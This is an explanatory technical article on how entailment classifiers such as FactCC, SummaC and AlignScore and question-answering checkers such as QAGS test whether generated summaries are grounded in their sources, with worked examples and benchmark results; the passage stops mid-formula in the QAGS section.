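# Checking whether generated text is grounded in its source: entailment classifiers and question answering without a reference answer

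## What a grounding check tests and how it is scored

A grounding check tests whether a source supports a text that a language model wrote. The source may be an article that the model had to summarise, or passages that a search system fetched before the model answered a question. The model or pipeline that runs the check, called the checker, usually judges the text one claim at a time, and a claim is usually one sentence.

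Take this short source, adapted from an example by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*:

> George Harrison, born on 25 February 1943, was the lead guitarist of the Beatles. His first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968.

Suppose a model reads it and writes three sentences:

- Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out.
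- *Wonderwall Music* came out in 1971.
- Harrison wrote "Here Comes the Sun".

A claim is grounded, or supported, if everything in it follows from the given source, whether or not it is true. The source supports the sentence about his age, although the reader has to subtract one date from another. It contradicts the 1971 date. The sentence about "Here Comes the Sun" is true, but the source neither supports nor contradicts it, so a grounding check should reject it along with the wrong date.

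A claim can also be grounded but false. If a misprint in the source put the album in 1978, the claim that Harrison was 35 at the time would be false, but a checker would be right to accept it because it follows from the source. The accuracy of the source has to be checked separately.

The survey *TRUE* (2022) adopts this strict definition because judgements of truth depend on what the judge knows and believes, whereas comparing two texts is a better-defined task. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the main public ranking of checkers, also separates grounded factuality from "closed book" accuracy, meaning whether a model gives right answers from memory.

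### Word overlap, and checking without a reference

Researchers long scored generated summaries by comparing them with a reference summary written by a person. The usual measure was ROUGE (Lin, 2004), which counts the words and word sequences that the two summaries share but does not use the source text.

A small change of wording can reverse a sentence's meaning but barely change a score based on word overlap. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and "I am not having vacation in Hawaii". The second sentence contains all six words of the first and four of its five pairs of adjacent words.

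In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE scores with annotators' judgements of faithfulness for summaries of 500 BBC articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A generated summary replaced him with a UKIP leader called Nigel who had already been elected mayor, and it scored 45.7 out of 100 on single-word ROUGE. An accurate summary scored higher, at 66.7. But over the whole sample, ROUGE's rank correlation with the annotators' judgements was 0.16 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering. A classifier that compared each summary with the article itself reached 0.43.

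All three annotators also marked material that the article did not support in 76.9% of the reference summaries, which BBC journalists had written. These summaries were the opening sentences of the articles, and journalists often put facts there that they do not repeat later. A generated summary that matches such a reference earns points for ungrounded words.

A reference-free check compares the generated text directly with the source. This makes it usable on live output, since nobody writes a correct answer in advance for every question a chatbot will receive. It still needs the source, and measuring how often the checker is right requires human labels on a test set. The check measures only whether the source supports the text. As Maynez and colleagues point out, a summariser that copied the first sentence of every article would pass every time. When they used their classifier to choose among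 the outputs of four summarisers, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%, while the single-word ROUGE score fell from 38.4 to 35.9.

### Natural language inference

The entailment classifier came from natural language inference (NLI), a task many years older than large language models. A model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction means the hypothesis cannot be true if the premise is, and neutral covers everything else. In a grounding check, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis.

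The labels are easiest to understand from how people wrote the training data. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues showed crowdworkers a photo's caption without the photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). This produced about 570,000 pairs. For *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), Williams, Nangia and Bowman used the same method on ten kinds of text, from telephone calls to government reports, and added 433,000 pairs. Maynez and colleagues trained their classifier on this second corpus, as did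 the builders of many later entailment classifiers.

None of these annotators had to apply formal logic. Bowman's workers could use the caption "and what you know about the world". This looser standard goes back to the first in a series of competitions, recorded in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). The organisers, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, counted a hypothesis as entailed if people would typically infer it. One of their texts mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have been badly wounded and died the next year, but the organisers marked the pair as true because the inference is very probable.

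Two years later, *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) counted a hypothesis as entailed if a reader with common background knowledge, such as that a capital lies in its own country, would judge it "most likely true" given the text. But if any part of the hypothesis did not follow, the answer was no. For example, a text in which a campaign group asks Italy's government to investigate Sony does not entail that the government is investigating Sony.

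This everyday standard mostly helps with grounding, because a checker that required proof would reject ordinary paraphrase. But background knowledge can also fill a gap that the source leaves open, and it is hard to tell interpreting a source from adding to it. Rashkin and colleagues give a borderline example in which the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know already that these three films make up the trilogy.

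Researchers turn the three labels into a verdict by treating entailment as supported and both contradiction and neutral as unsupported. *TRUE* does this with its fact-verification datasets, and *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) does it with the data used to train a small checker. Merging the two labels loses information that an editor would want, since a wrong date needs correcting and an unsourced fact may only need a source. But it also avoids having to decide whether two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which contradict each other if they are about the same boat and are neutral if they are about different boats. In either case, a source about the Pacific does not support a claim about the Atlantic, so a grounding check marks the claim unsupported.

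The other main way to check grounding is question answering. One model writes questions about the generated text, another answers them from the source, and the checker compares those answers with the ones the generated text gives. Maynez and colleagues tried an early version, whose scores barely correlated (0.04) with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness.

### Errors that contradict the source and errors that add to it

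The two kinds of failure arise differently and occur at very different rates, but most checkers merge them. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if the model misrepresented material from the source, and extrinsic if it added something that a reader cannot infer from the source. The 1971 release date is an intrinsic error, and "Here Comes the Sun" is an extrinsic one.

Later writers, including Huang and colleagues, equate intrinsic errors with contradiction and extrinsic errors with the neutral label, but these categories don't always match. For example, one summary of the Goldsmith article called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic because the words come from the article. But they fault the description because the article does not confirm it, so an entailment classifier could reasonably return neutral.

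Additions were by far the more common error. Across the four summarisers, 63% to 72% of summaries contained at least one, while 17% to 20% contained an intrinsic error. A checker that looked only for contradictions would therefore have missed most of the errors. Those systems are now old, but Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that leading models still add claims that the source does not support.

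Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues think a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is better and factually correct, just as a good sports report draws on the reporter's understanding of the game. In their data, however, over 90% of the extrinsic errors were also false, so this exception would rarely have applied. They did find that summarisers pretrained on large amounts of text made true additions more often than the others. If that trend has continued, a strict grounding check now rejects more true sentences than it would have in 2020. A practical argument for the strict rule is that a checker with only the source cannot tell a true addition from a false one.

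### The attribution standard

NLI labels describe a relation between two sentences, but generated text often does not come in that form. Rashkin and colleagues at Google Research wrote "attributable to identified sources", a standard for human judges that handles such text. Under its core test, a sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, at some chosen level of confidence, with the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

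Before that test, human judges check whether the sentence is interpretable. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how old Harrison was when the album came out, and the chatbot replies "he was 25 years old". Judges cannot check this against a source until they know who "he" is and which moment is meant. They therefore evaluate the full statement that the reply makes in context, which is that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out. If the context does not make the meaning clear, the sentence fails at this stage. An automatic checker that receives only the reply lacks the conversation that the judges used.

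Annotators first see the output and any earlier turns of the conversation, but not the source, and say whether they can interpret all of the output. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, because annotators who can see it tend to use it to work out what an unclear pronoun refers to without noticing. Annotators then see the source and say whether it fully supports all the information in the output. They answer no if any detail is unsupported, the wording is misleading, or important context has been lost. They do not judge the quality of the source, which is left to other measures.

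This is stricter than the PASCAL rule. Rashkin's annotators were told to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, while the PASCAL annotators accepted whatever was very probable. A classifier trained on the looser labels can therefore disagree with a strict judge without misinterpreting either text.

### Thresholds, rates and balanced accuracy

Most checkers score a claim on a scale, such as 0 to 1, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. A claim that scores 0.73 counts as supported if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8. Tang and colleagues use the midpoint of the scale, which is 0.5 for most checkers. They add that most scores fall near the two ends, so small changes to the threshold make little difference. Users can also tune the threshold separately for each kind of text. The LLM-AggreFact maintainers don't do this for their ranking, but they advise users to explore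 it.

Raising the threshold makes a checker reject more claims of both kinds, so a fair score has to keep track of two rates:

- The true-positive rate is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts.
- The true-negative rate is the share of unsupported claims that it catches.

Balanced accuracy is their mean. With TP and FN for the supported claims that the checker accepts and rejects, and TN and FP for the unsupported claims that it rejects and accepts,

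balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

Balanced accuracy is used instead of plain accuracy because unsupported claims are often rare. AggreFact-CNN, a much-used test set of news summaries, has 501 supported claims and 57 unsupported ones. A checker that accepts every claim is right on 501 of 558, or 89.8%. Its true-positive rate is 100% and its true-negative rate is 0%, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50%, the same as for guessing.

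The difference also matters when comparing real systems. Hobbs and Hinson ran two systems on these claims. One is their own commercial engine, which combines the answers of three models. The other is Reader A, one of those three models used alone. Reader A is a decision model, a type released in 2026 that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

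| Checker | Supported claims accepted (of 501) | Unsupported claims caught (of 57) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 501 | 0 | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| Reader A | 488 | 21 | 91.2% | 67.1% |
| Engine | 476 | 33 | 91.2% | 76.5% |

Each system judges 509 claims correctly. The engine catches twelve more unsupported claims than Reader A and wrongly rejects twelve more supported ones, but its balanced accuracy is 9.3 points higher because each unsupported claim counts almost nine times as much as a supported one. The engine's advantage looks smaller to someone reviewing the flagged claims. It flags 58 claims, of which 33 are unsupported (57%), while Reader A flags 34, of which 21 are (62%). Giving so much weight to a few claims also makes the score noisy. One extra catch moves it by 0.9 points, and Hobbs and Hinson give a 95% interval of 69.8 to 83.0 for the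 engine on this set.

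## FactCC and SummaC: applying entailment classifiers to whole documents

An entailment classifier learns from pairs of short texts, but a news article can run to fifty sentences. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tried several ways to apply these classifiers to long documents, and the earliest results were poor. Some gave the classifier the whole article at once, others gave it one source sentence at a time or chunks of a few hundred words, and most also changed the training data.

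### Reranking summaries by entailment

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used entailment classifiers to choose among summaries. While a summariser writes, it keeps a list of candidate summaries, and it normally outputs the one it rates most probable. Falke and colleagues output the candidate with the best entailment score instead. To compute the score, the classifier compares each summary sentence with every sentence of the article and keeps the highest entailment probability. The score of the summary is the mean of these maxima. For a summary S with sentences s₁ to sₙ and an article D,

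score(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max over d in D of N(d, sⱼ),

where N(d, s) is the probability, according to the classifier, that sentence d entails sentence s.

They tested this on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Crowdworkers judged 100 summaries from each of three summarisers and found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of them. In one faulty summary, Prince George "is due to give birth to her second child", because the summariser attached the duchess's pregnancy to her son. Falke and colleagues then used a classifier called ESIM to rerank 100 candidate summaries per article from the summariser with the 26% error rate, and the share of faulty summaries rose to 29%.

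This result is weak evidence that entailment does harm, though it is often cited as such. Reranking replaced 11 faulty summaries with correct ones and 14 correct ones with faulty ones, and a net increase of three faulty summaries in a hundred could easily be chance. The choice of classifier also mattered a great deal. On 107 validation articles, each with both correct and faulty summaries among five candidates, the summariser's own ranking put a faulty one first 42.1% of the time. An older classifier, the decomposable attention model, raised that to 51.4%, about the same as a random order. ESIM lowered it to 39.3%, and BERT, a pretrained language model then about a year old, lowered it to 28.0%. Falke and colleagues did not yet have the BERT classifier when they ran the human evaluation on the test articles, so the 29% comes from a weaker one.

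Even BERT made errors that a human reader would spot immediately. One article reported that a home built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection the day after he died. In one candidate sentence, the home was "built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five classifiers in the study gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Almost every word of it occurs in the source, and Falke and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on this overlap, the same weakness that makes ROUGE a poor test of grounding.

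### FactCC: training on artificial errors

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) reported the other discouraging result in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They trained BERT on MNLI, the corpus of Williams and colleagues, and gave it a whole article as the premise and one summary sentence as the hypothesis. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5% on 503 claims that they had labelled themselves, and 52.1% when they trained it on a fact-checking dataset instead. Both scores are barely better than guessing.

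Their set-up may be part of the problem. They removed every neutral example from both datasets before training, so the classifier was not trained on claims that add a fact not found in the source.

Kryściński and colleagues considered comparing sentence with sentence, as Falke and colleagues had done, and decided against it. A source sentence may contain a pronoun that only an earlier sentence explains, and a summary sentence may draw on several parts of the article. They kept the whole article as the premise and changed the training data. Nobody had a large set of labelled summaries, and crowdworkers agreed with one another too little to produce one cheaply, so they generated examples by rule:

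1. Pick a random sentence from a news article. The article contains it, so it counts as a supported claim.
2. Translate the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. The resulting paraphrase also counts as supported.
3. Turn these supported sentences into unsupported ones by swapping a name, a number or date, or a pronoun, or by adding or removing "not".
4. Duplicate or delete a few words at random in both kinds of sentence, to prepare the checker for the slips of generated text.

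In the paper's examples, "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted", and a lien of $12.6 million becomes one of $3.45 million. The name rule replaces a name with any other person, place or institution from the same article, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The procedure produced just over a million examples, about half of them unsupported. FactCC is BERT trained on these examples to label a claim as consistent or inconsistent with the whole article. It scored 74.2% on the 503 claims, about 22 points above the two earlier classifiers.

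The rules also record where each sentence came from and which words they changed. A second version, FactCCX, uses this record to learn to mark the passage of the article that should contain the support and the words of the claim that look wrong. For example, one article quotes a publicist, Angela Moore, as saying that the blues guitarist B.B. King was back home resting. A summariser wrote that Moore was back home resting, and FactCCX rejected the claim and highlighted a span in both the article and the claim.

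The extra tasks lowered accuracy by 1.3 points but helped people check claims by hand. With the highlights, crowdworkers took 178 seconds per task instead of 225, and their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement of 0.25 is still low, which suggests that the labelling is hard.

FactCC did much worse on datasets other than its own. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tested it on six labelled datasets in *SUMMAC*. It reached 75.9% balanced accuracy on its own test claims but 59.4% on FRANK, which covers nine summarisers and two sources of news. It reached 57.6% on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled.

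### Why artificial errors differ from real ones

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, sorted errors by hand to find the reason, using real summaries and sentences that rules like FactCC's had corrupted. They found two quite different error patterns in the real summaries, depending on the dataset.

Summarisers for CNN and Daily Mail articles mostly copy and condense. About 14% of their summaries contained an error, usually because the model misreported an event when it shortened a sentence or merged two. One summary placed two Delaware boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there. Summarisers for the BBC articles rewrite far more freely, and 60% of the errors from BART, then a leading model, were information that the article does not contain.

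The rules produce few errors of either kind. They mostly swap names and other nouns, and the garbled events they produce come almost entirely from swapped pronouns. The rest of each altered sentence stays close to the original in the article. A classifier can therefore do well in training by finding the near-copy and detecting the changed word, but that helps little when a sentence has no near-copy.

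The scores fit this explanation. Goyal and Durrett's classifiers were right on over 90% of artificial examples held out from training. On real summaries, their balanced accuracy was 72% to 77% for CNN and Daily Mail but only 51% to 54% for BBC, barely above guessing.

Goyal and Durrett also tried more natural artificial errors, using the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model because they expected it to stray from the original the way a summariser does. Classifiers trained on these examples scored 64% to 72% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries but were again close to chance on BBC summaries.

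Training on human labels worked better when the test summaries came from the same source as the training data. With 2,000 hand-labelled BBC summaries, a classifier that learned one verdict per summary reached 65.6% on other BBC summaries. Another, which learned from labels on the grammatical links between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject, reached 78.7%. But on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the best classifier trained on these labels reached 55.9%. It had apparently learned patterns specific to the systems that wrote the BBC summaries, much as FactCC had learned patterns specific to the rules that generated its training data.

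### SummaC: comparing pairs of sentences

Laban and colleagues went back to ordinary entailment classifiers and changed their input. They attributed the failure of earlier attempts to a mismatch in input length. The classifiers had learned from single sentences, and in pilot experiments they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) reports that the average premise in widely used training sets is 16 to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the average hypothesis is 9 to 19.

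SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the classifier on every pair. In the published example the source has four sentences and the summary three, which gives a 4-by-3 matrix of entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
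| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

Source sentence 2 supports the first summary sentence and source sentence 3 supports the second, but nothing supports the third. The mean of the three maxima is 0.67, and without the third sentence it would be 0.985. A classifier given the whole document and the whole summary at once returned 0.91, so it missed the unsupported sentence.

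This simpler version of SummaC needs no training of its own. It uses the same formula as Falke and colleagues, which finds each summary sentence's highest entailment score against any source sentence and then averages those scores. The length mismatch cannot explain why Falke and colleagues' reranking failed, because they were already comparing single sentences. The quality of the classifier is a better explanation. Laban and colleagues tested different classifiers with this formula on their benchmark, where the decomposable attention model scored 56.9% and their best classifier scored 72.1%.

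The column maxima are enough to judge each claim, and the third sentence fails with a score of 0.04. However, the datasets label whole summaries, so SummaC has to reduce the maxima to one number, and taking the mean reduces the effect of a single bad sentence. The example summary has a mean of 0.67, so it would pass with a threshold of 0.5. Instead of using a fixed threshold, Laban and colleagues choose one for each dataset on validation data.

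Taking the mean of the maxima scored 72.1%, against 68.8% for taking the lowest. The lowest seems closer to the definition, since one unsupported sentence makes the summary unsupported. A likely reason it did worse is that the classifier sometimes gives a supported sentence a low score, which then becomes the score for the whole summary.

The maximum has a similar weakness, since a single mistaken score in the column can decide the result. Laban and colleagues' second version uses the whole column, sorting the scores into bins of equal width and counting how many fall into each. With five bins, the first column of the example (0.02, 0.98, 0.43, 0.00) becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two scores lie below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8. The third column becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. A small convolution layer, here equivalent to one learned weight per bin, turns each list of counts into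 a score for that column's sentence. The summary's score is the mean of these sentence scores.

The real system has 50 bins, and Laban and colleagues learned their weights from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. This seems a safer way to use such data than training FactCC on it, because a system with only 50 weights to learn can learn little about what a swapped name looks like. But it is harder to see why a summary scored badly, since no single source sentence accounts for the score.

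### The six-dataset benchmark

To compare checkers, Laban and colleagues gathered the six largest datasets of labelled summaries, all from news, and reduced every label to consistent or inconsistent. The share of consistent summaries ranges from under 7% to over 90% across the datasets, so they scored the checkers by balanced accuracy and gave each dataset equal weight in the mean. The table shows the main results as percentages, and the number of documents each checker processed per minute on one graphics processor.

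| Checker | Mean | Documents per minute | FactCC | SummEval | FRANK | CoGenSumm | XSumFaith | Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, whole document | 61.3 | 6,200 | 61.3 | 66.6 | 63.6 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| FactCC | 62.8 | 13,900 | 75.9 | 60.1 | 59.4 | 63.1 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| QuestEval | 69.4 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 62.6 | 62.1 | 70.3 |
| SummaC, best sentence | 72.1 | 435 | 83.8 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 70.4 | 58.4 | 62.0 |
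| SummaC, histogram | 74.4 | 433 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 64.7 | 66.4 | 62.7 |

The histogram version scores highest, at 74.4%. QuestEval, a checker that generates and answers questions about the two texts, scores five points below the histogram version, and whole-document entailment scores thirteen points below it.

The histogram version's lead varies by dataset. QuestEval is clearly better on Polytope and about equal on FRANK. Compared with the best-sentence version, the histogram version scores eight points higher on XSumFaith, the BBC summaries, but almost six lower on CoGenSumm, which comes from Falke and colleagues' annotations. It also had an advantage on the FactCC claims, where it scored 89.5%, because it learned its weights from FactCC's training data and Laban and colleagues chose its settings on FactCC's validation data.

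Polytope may be the least reliable of the six. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, left it out of their tests because some of its negative labels do not mark factual errors. Without it, the means would be 76.8% for the histogram version and 69.2% for QuestEval, and the gap would widen to more than seven points.

SummaC is slower than running the classifier once on the whole document. The articles in the speed test averaged 33 sentences, so checking a three-sentence summary takes about a hundred runs, one for each pair of document and summary sentences. It is still about nineteen times faster than QuestEval. Laban and colleagues point out that a checker must be fast to be usable for training a summariser, because it may have to score a great many drafts.

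Their ablation on granularity tests the diagnosis itself. They cut the source into pieces of different sizes and ran two classifiers, one trained on MNLI alone and the other on MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset built from edits to Wikipedia. These are the benchmark means for the best-sentence version, with the summary split into sentences:

| Source read as | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
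|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraphs | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Pairs of sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Single sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |

The diagnosis holds only for the MNLI classifier, which gains about 13 points when the document is split. The other classifier does as well, or slightly better, when it reads the whole document instead of single sentences. Laban and colleagues still recommend splitting, mainly because the histogram version needs several scores per claim and beats the results in both columns here, with 74.4% on single sentences and 74.7% on pairs.

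The trouble with long inputs therefore came from particular classifiers rather than from entailment itself. Training on VitaminC may not explain all of the improvement, because the two classifiers also started from different pretrained models. Laban and colleagues did find that training data matters in general. The best-sentence version scored only 66.6% when its classifier was trained on SNLI, the photo-caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues.

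They also tried using all three labels. With the best classifier, the entailment probability alone gave 74.4%, and adding the contradiction probability gave 74.0%. Contradiction alone still reached 72.5%, although many errors in these datasets are additions that don't contradict the source. This is partly because the threshold can be set very low, so that a claim passes only if the classifier gives contradiction a very low probability.

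### What the best single sentence assumes

Falke and colleagues justify the maximum by noting that one source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence. But the maximum also gives a claim a low score if no single source sentence entails it, even if several sentences together do. In the George Harrison example, the first sentence of the source gives his date of birth and the second gives the album's release date. Neither sentence alone entails that he was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, so even a perfect classifier would reject this supported claim. Even the release date depends on the first sentence, because the second refers to the album only as "his".

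*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* suggests how often this could matter. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 48% of summary sentences combine more than one source sentence. In at least half of these, the source sentences do not fit within a window of five, so reading the source two sentences at a time would rarely help. In a set of government reports, 64% of the combinations span at least 15 sentences, and in a set of chemistry texts 71% do. These figures come from matching words, which shows where a summary sentence got its wording, so some of these sentences may still have enough support in one place.

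Taking the maximum can also let false claims pass, especially when the source is long, because each additional source sentence gives the classifier another chance to return a high score by mistake. All five classifiers made this mistake with the home "built for inspection".

### AlignScore: larger chunks and more kinds of training data

AlignScore (2023) kept SummaC's maximum and mean but gave the classifier longer source passages and trained it on much more varied data. It was the leading checker for about a year, until small checkers trained on purpose-built data and general language models used as judges outperformed it.

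*Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an extended version by the same developers. The paper uses "aligned" to describe a text that is grounded in its source. For example, "I have been in the US" is aligned with "I have been in Kentucky, Kirby".

Many language tasks involve judgements of this kind, and AlignScore was trained on seven of them: entailment, fact verification, paraphrase detection, question answering, semantic similarity, document retrieval and summarisation. Each training example is converted into a labelled pair of texts, a source and a claim. For question answering, the source is the passage, and a separate model rewrites the question and its answer as a statement, which becomes the claim. For retrieval, the document is the source and the search query is the claim.

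Some tasks use two labels, some three and some a number between 0 and 1, so the model has a separate output for each format. The underlying model is RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Training on 4.7 million examples took five days on eight graphics processors.

To check a text, AlignScore proceeds in four steps:

1. Split the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, or around ten sentences of news.
2. Split the generated text into sentences.
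3. For each sentence, compute the probability that each chunk supports it and keep the highest.
4. Take the mean over all the sentences.

The chunks relax SummaC's assumption but don't remove it. The classifier now receives Harrison's birth date and the release date together, but not two facts from opposite ends of a long report. Zha and colleagues also state that they assume the generated sentences are self-contained. "He was 25 at the time" becomes unclear once the splitting step separates it from the sentence that names Harrison.

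Wang and colleagues later tested AlignScore against the older checkers. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen supported text above a randomly chosen unsupported one. As with balanced accuracy, guessing gives 50%. On the SummaC benchmark without Polytope, AlignScore and the question-answering checker QAFactEval both scored 82.9%, and the SummaC checker scored 80.5%. Wang and colleagues skipped AlignScore's usual text cleanup, which lowered its score somewhat.

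The difference was much larger on SummEdits, a set of summaries from ten domains, including sales calls, legislation and Shakespeare, into which GPT-3.5 had inserted errors. AlignScore reached 80.6% there, QAFactEval 69.4% and SummaC 59.6%. AlignScore's varied training data probably helped it outside news. But the errors in SummEdits are also artificial, and given Goyal and Durrett's results, AlignScore may not have the same lead on real errors.

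At the time, AlignScore also performed about as well as GPT-3.5, a much larger model. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly whether a summary was consistent, it reached a balanced accuracy of 73.5% on the SummaC benchmark. AlignScore reached 74.0% and was about three times as fast. With ten worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 reached 76.7%.

AlignScore could still fail on small changes in spelling or number formatting. For a source in which Marie Louise was 18 when she married Napoleon, it scored the correct claim at 0.99 and a claim about "Mari Louze" at 0.97. For a source that listed the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 feet, it scored a claim with "2,000 ft" at 0.98 and the same claim with "2000 ft" at 0.02.

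Wang and colleagues traced some of the trouble to the training data. Many question-answering datasets contain only correct answers, so AlignScore used another model to generate wrong ones. Many of these were the same as the right answer or very close to it, and the training set then labelled supported claims as unsupported. Wang and colleagues removed such cases, dropped four datasets that did not help, and kept about a tenth of the original number of examples. They also tried DeBERTa, a newer pretrained model, in place of RoBERTa. The scores below are mean AUC over three benchmarks.

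| Model | Training | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Existing entailment data only | 71.6 |
| DeBERTa | Existing entailment data only | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa (AlignScore) | 4.7 million examples | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 84.1 |
| DeBERTa | Entailment data, then 452,000 cleaned examples | 86.0 |
| DeBERTa | The same, plus artificial name and number errors | 86.4 |

Cleaning the data removed 90% of the examples and improved RoBERTa by about a point. The last row adds training examples with altered names and numbers, as in FactCC. On a test made of such alterations, the extra examples raised the AUC for names from 64.0% to 84.8%, but on the three benchmarks they added only 0.4 points.

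The most surprising result is in the second row, where a ready-made DeBERTa entailment classifier scored within about a point of AlignScore without its special training. A ready-made RoBERTa classifier scored more than eleven points below AlignScore. The two classifiers were trained on largely the same kinds of entailment data, so much of the gap between them probably comes from their pretrained models.

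## QAGS and QAFactEval: checking a text by asking questions

An entailment classifier gives one score to a whole claim. A sentence with the right date but the wrong town may get a low score, but an editor still has to find the wrong detail. Question answering seemed to solve this problem, because a checker can ask about each detail separately, and a mismatched answer should point to the mistake. Between 2020 and 2022, question-answering checkers competed with entailment classifiers for the best scores. They judged whole summaries well, but a 2022 test found that they were poor at locating errors.

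The idea came from human evaluation of summaries, in which one person wrote questions about an article and another tried to answer them after reading only the summary. This method shows whether a summary covers the important facts. A test of grounding instead needs questions about the generated text and answers from the source.

### The pipeline on one sentence

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a pipeline called QAGS. One of their examples is an article about an attack in London. A man called Usman Khan stabbed people at Fishmongers' Hall with a large knife, and a bystander sprayed him with a fire extinguisher. The summary sentence names the attacker as Faisal Khan, puts the attack in "a Cambridge University building" on Friday afternoon, and arms him with both the knife and the extinguisher. QAGS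 checks it in six steps:

1. Select the answers. A parser picks out the names and noun phrases in the sentence, such as "Faisal Khan".
2. Write the questions. A language model receives the summary with one of these phrases marked and writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "What is the attacker's name?"
3. Filter the questions. A question-answering model tries to answer each question from the summary itself, and QAGS discards those it cannot answer. Some later pipelines also discard a question if the model returns a different phrase from the one marked in step 2.
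4. Answer from the source. The same model looks for each answer in the article and either extracts a phrase or returns "unanswerable".
5. Compare the two answers. QAGS uses a word-overlap score called F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers.
6. Average the scores over all the questions.

The table shows four of the published questions and answers. The overlap scores are calculated from the answers, leaving out "a".

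| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0.00 |
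| **Mean** | | | **0.38** |

The mean is low, as it should be, and an editor can see from the rows what to check. But the wrong name still gets half credit because the surname matches.

Wang, Cho and Lewis define the score that QAGS approximates as an expected similarity. For a source X and a summary Y,

score = E over Q ~ p(Q | Y) of [ D( p(A | Q, X), p(A | Q, Y) ) ].

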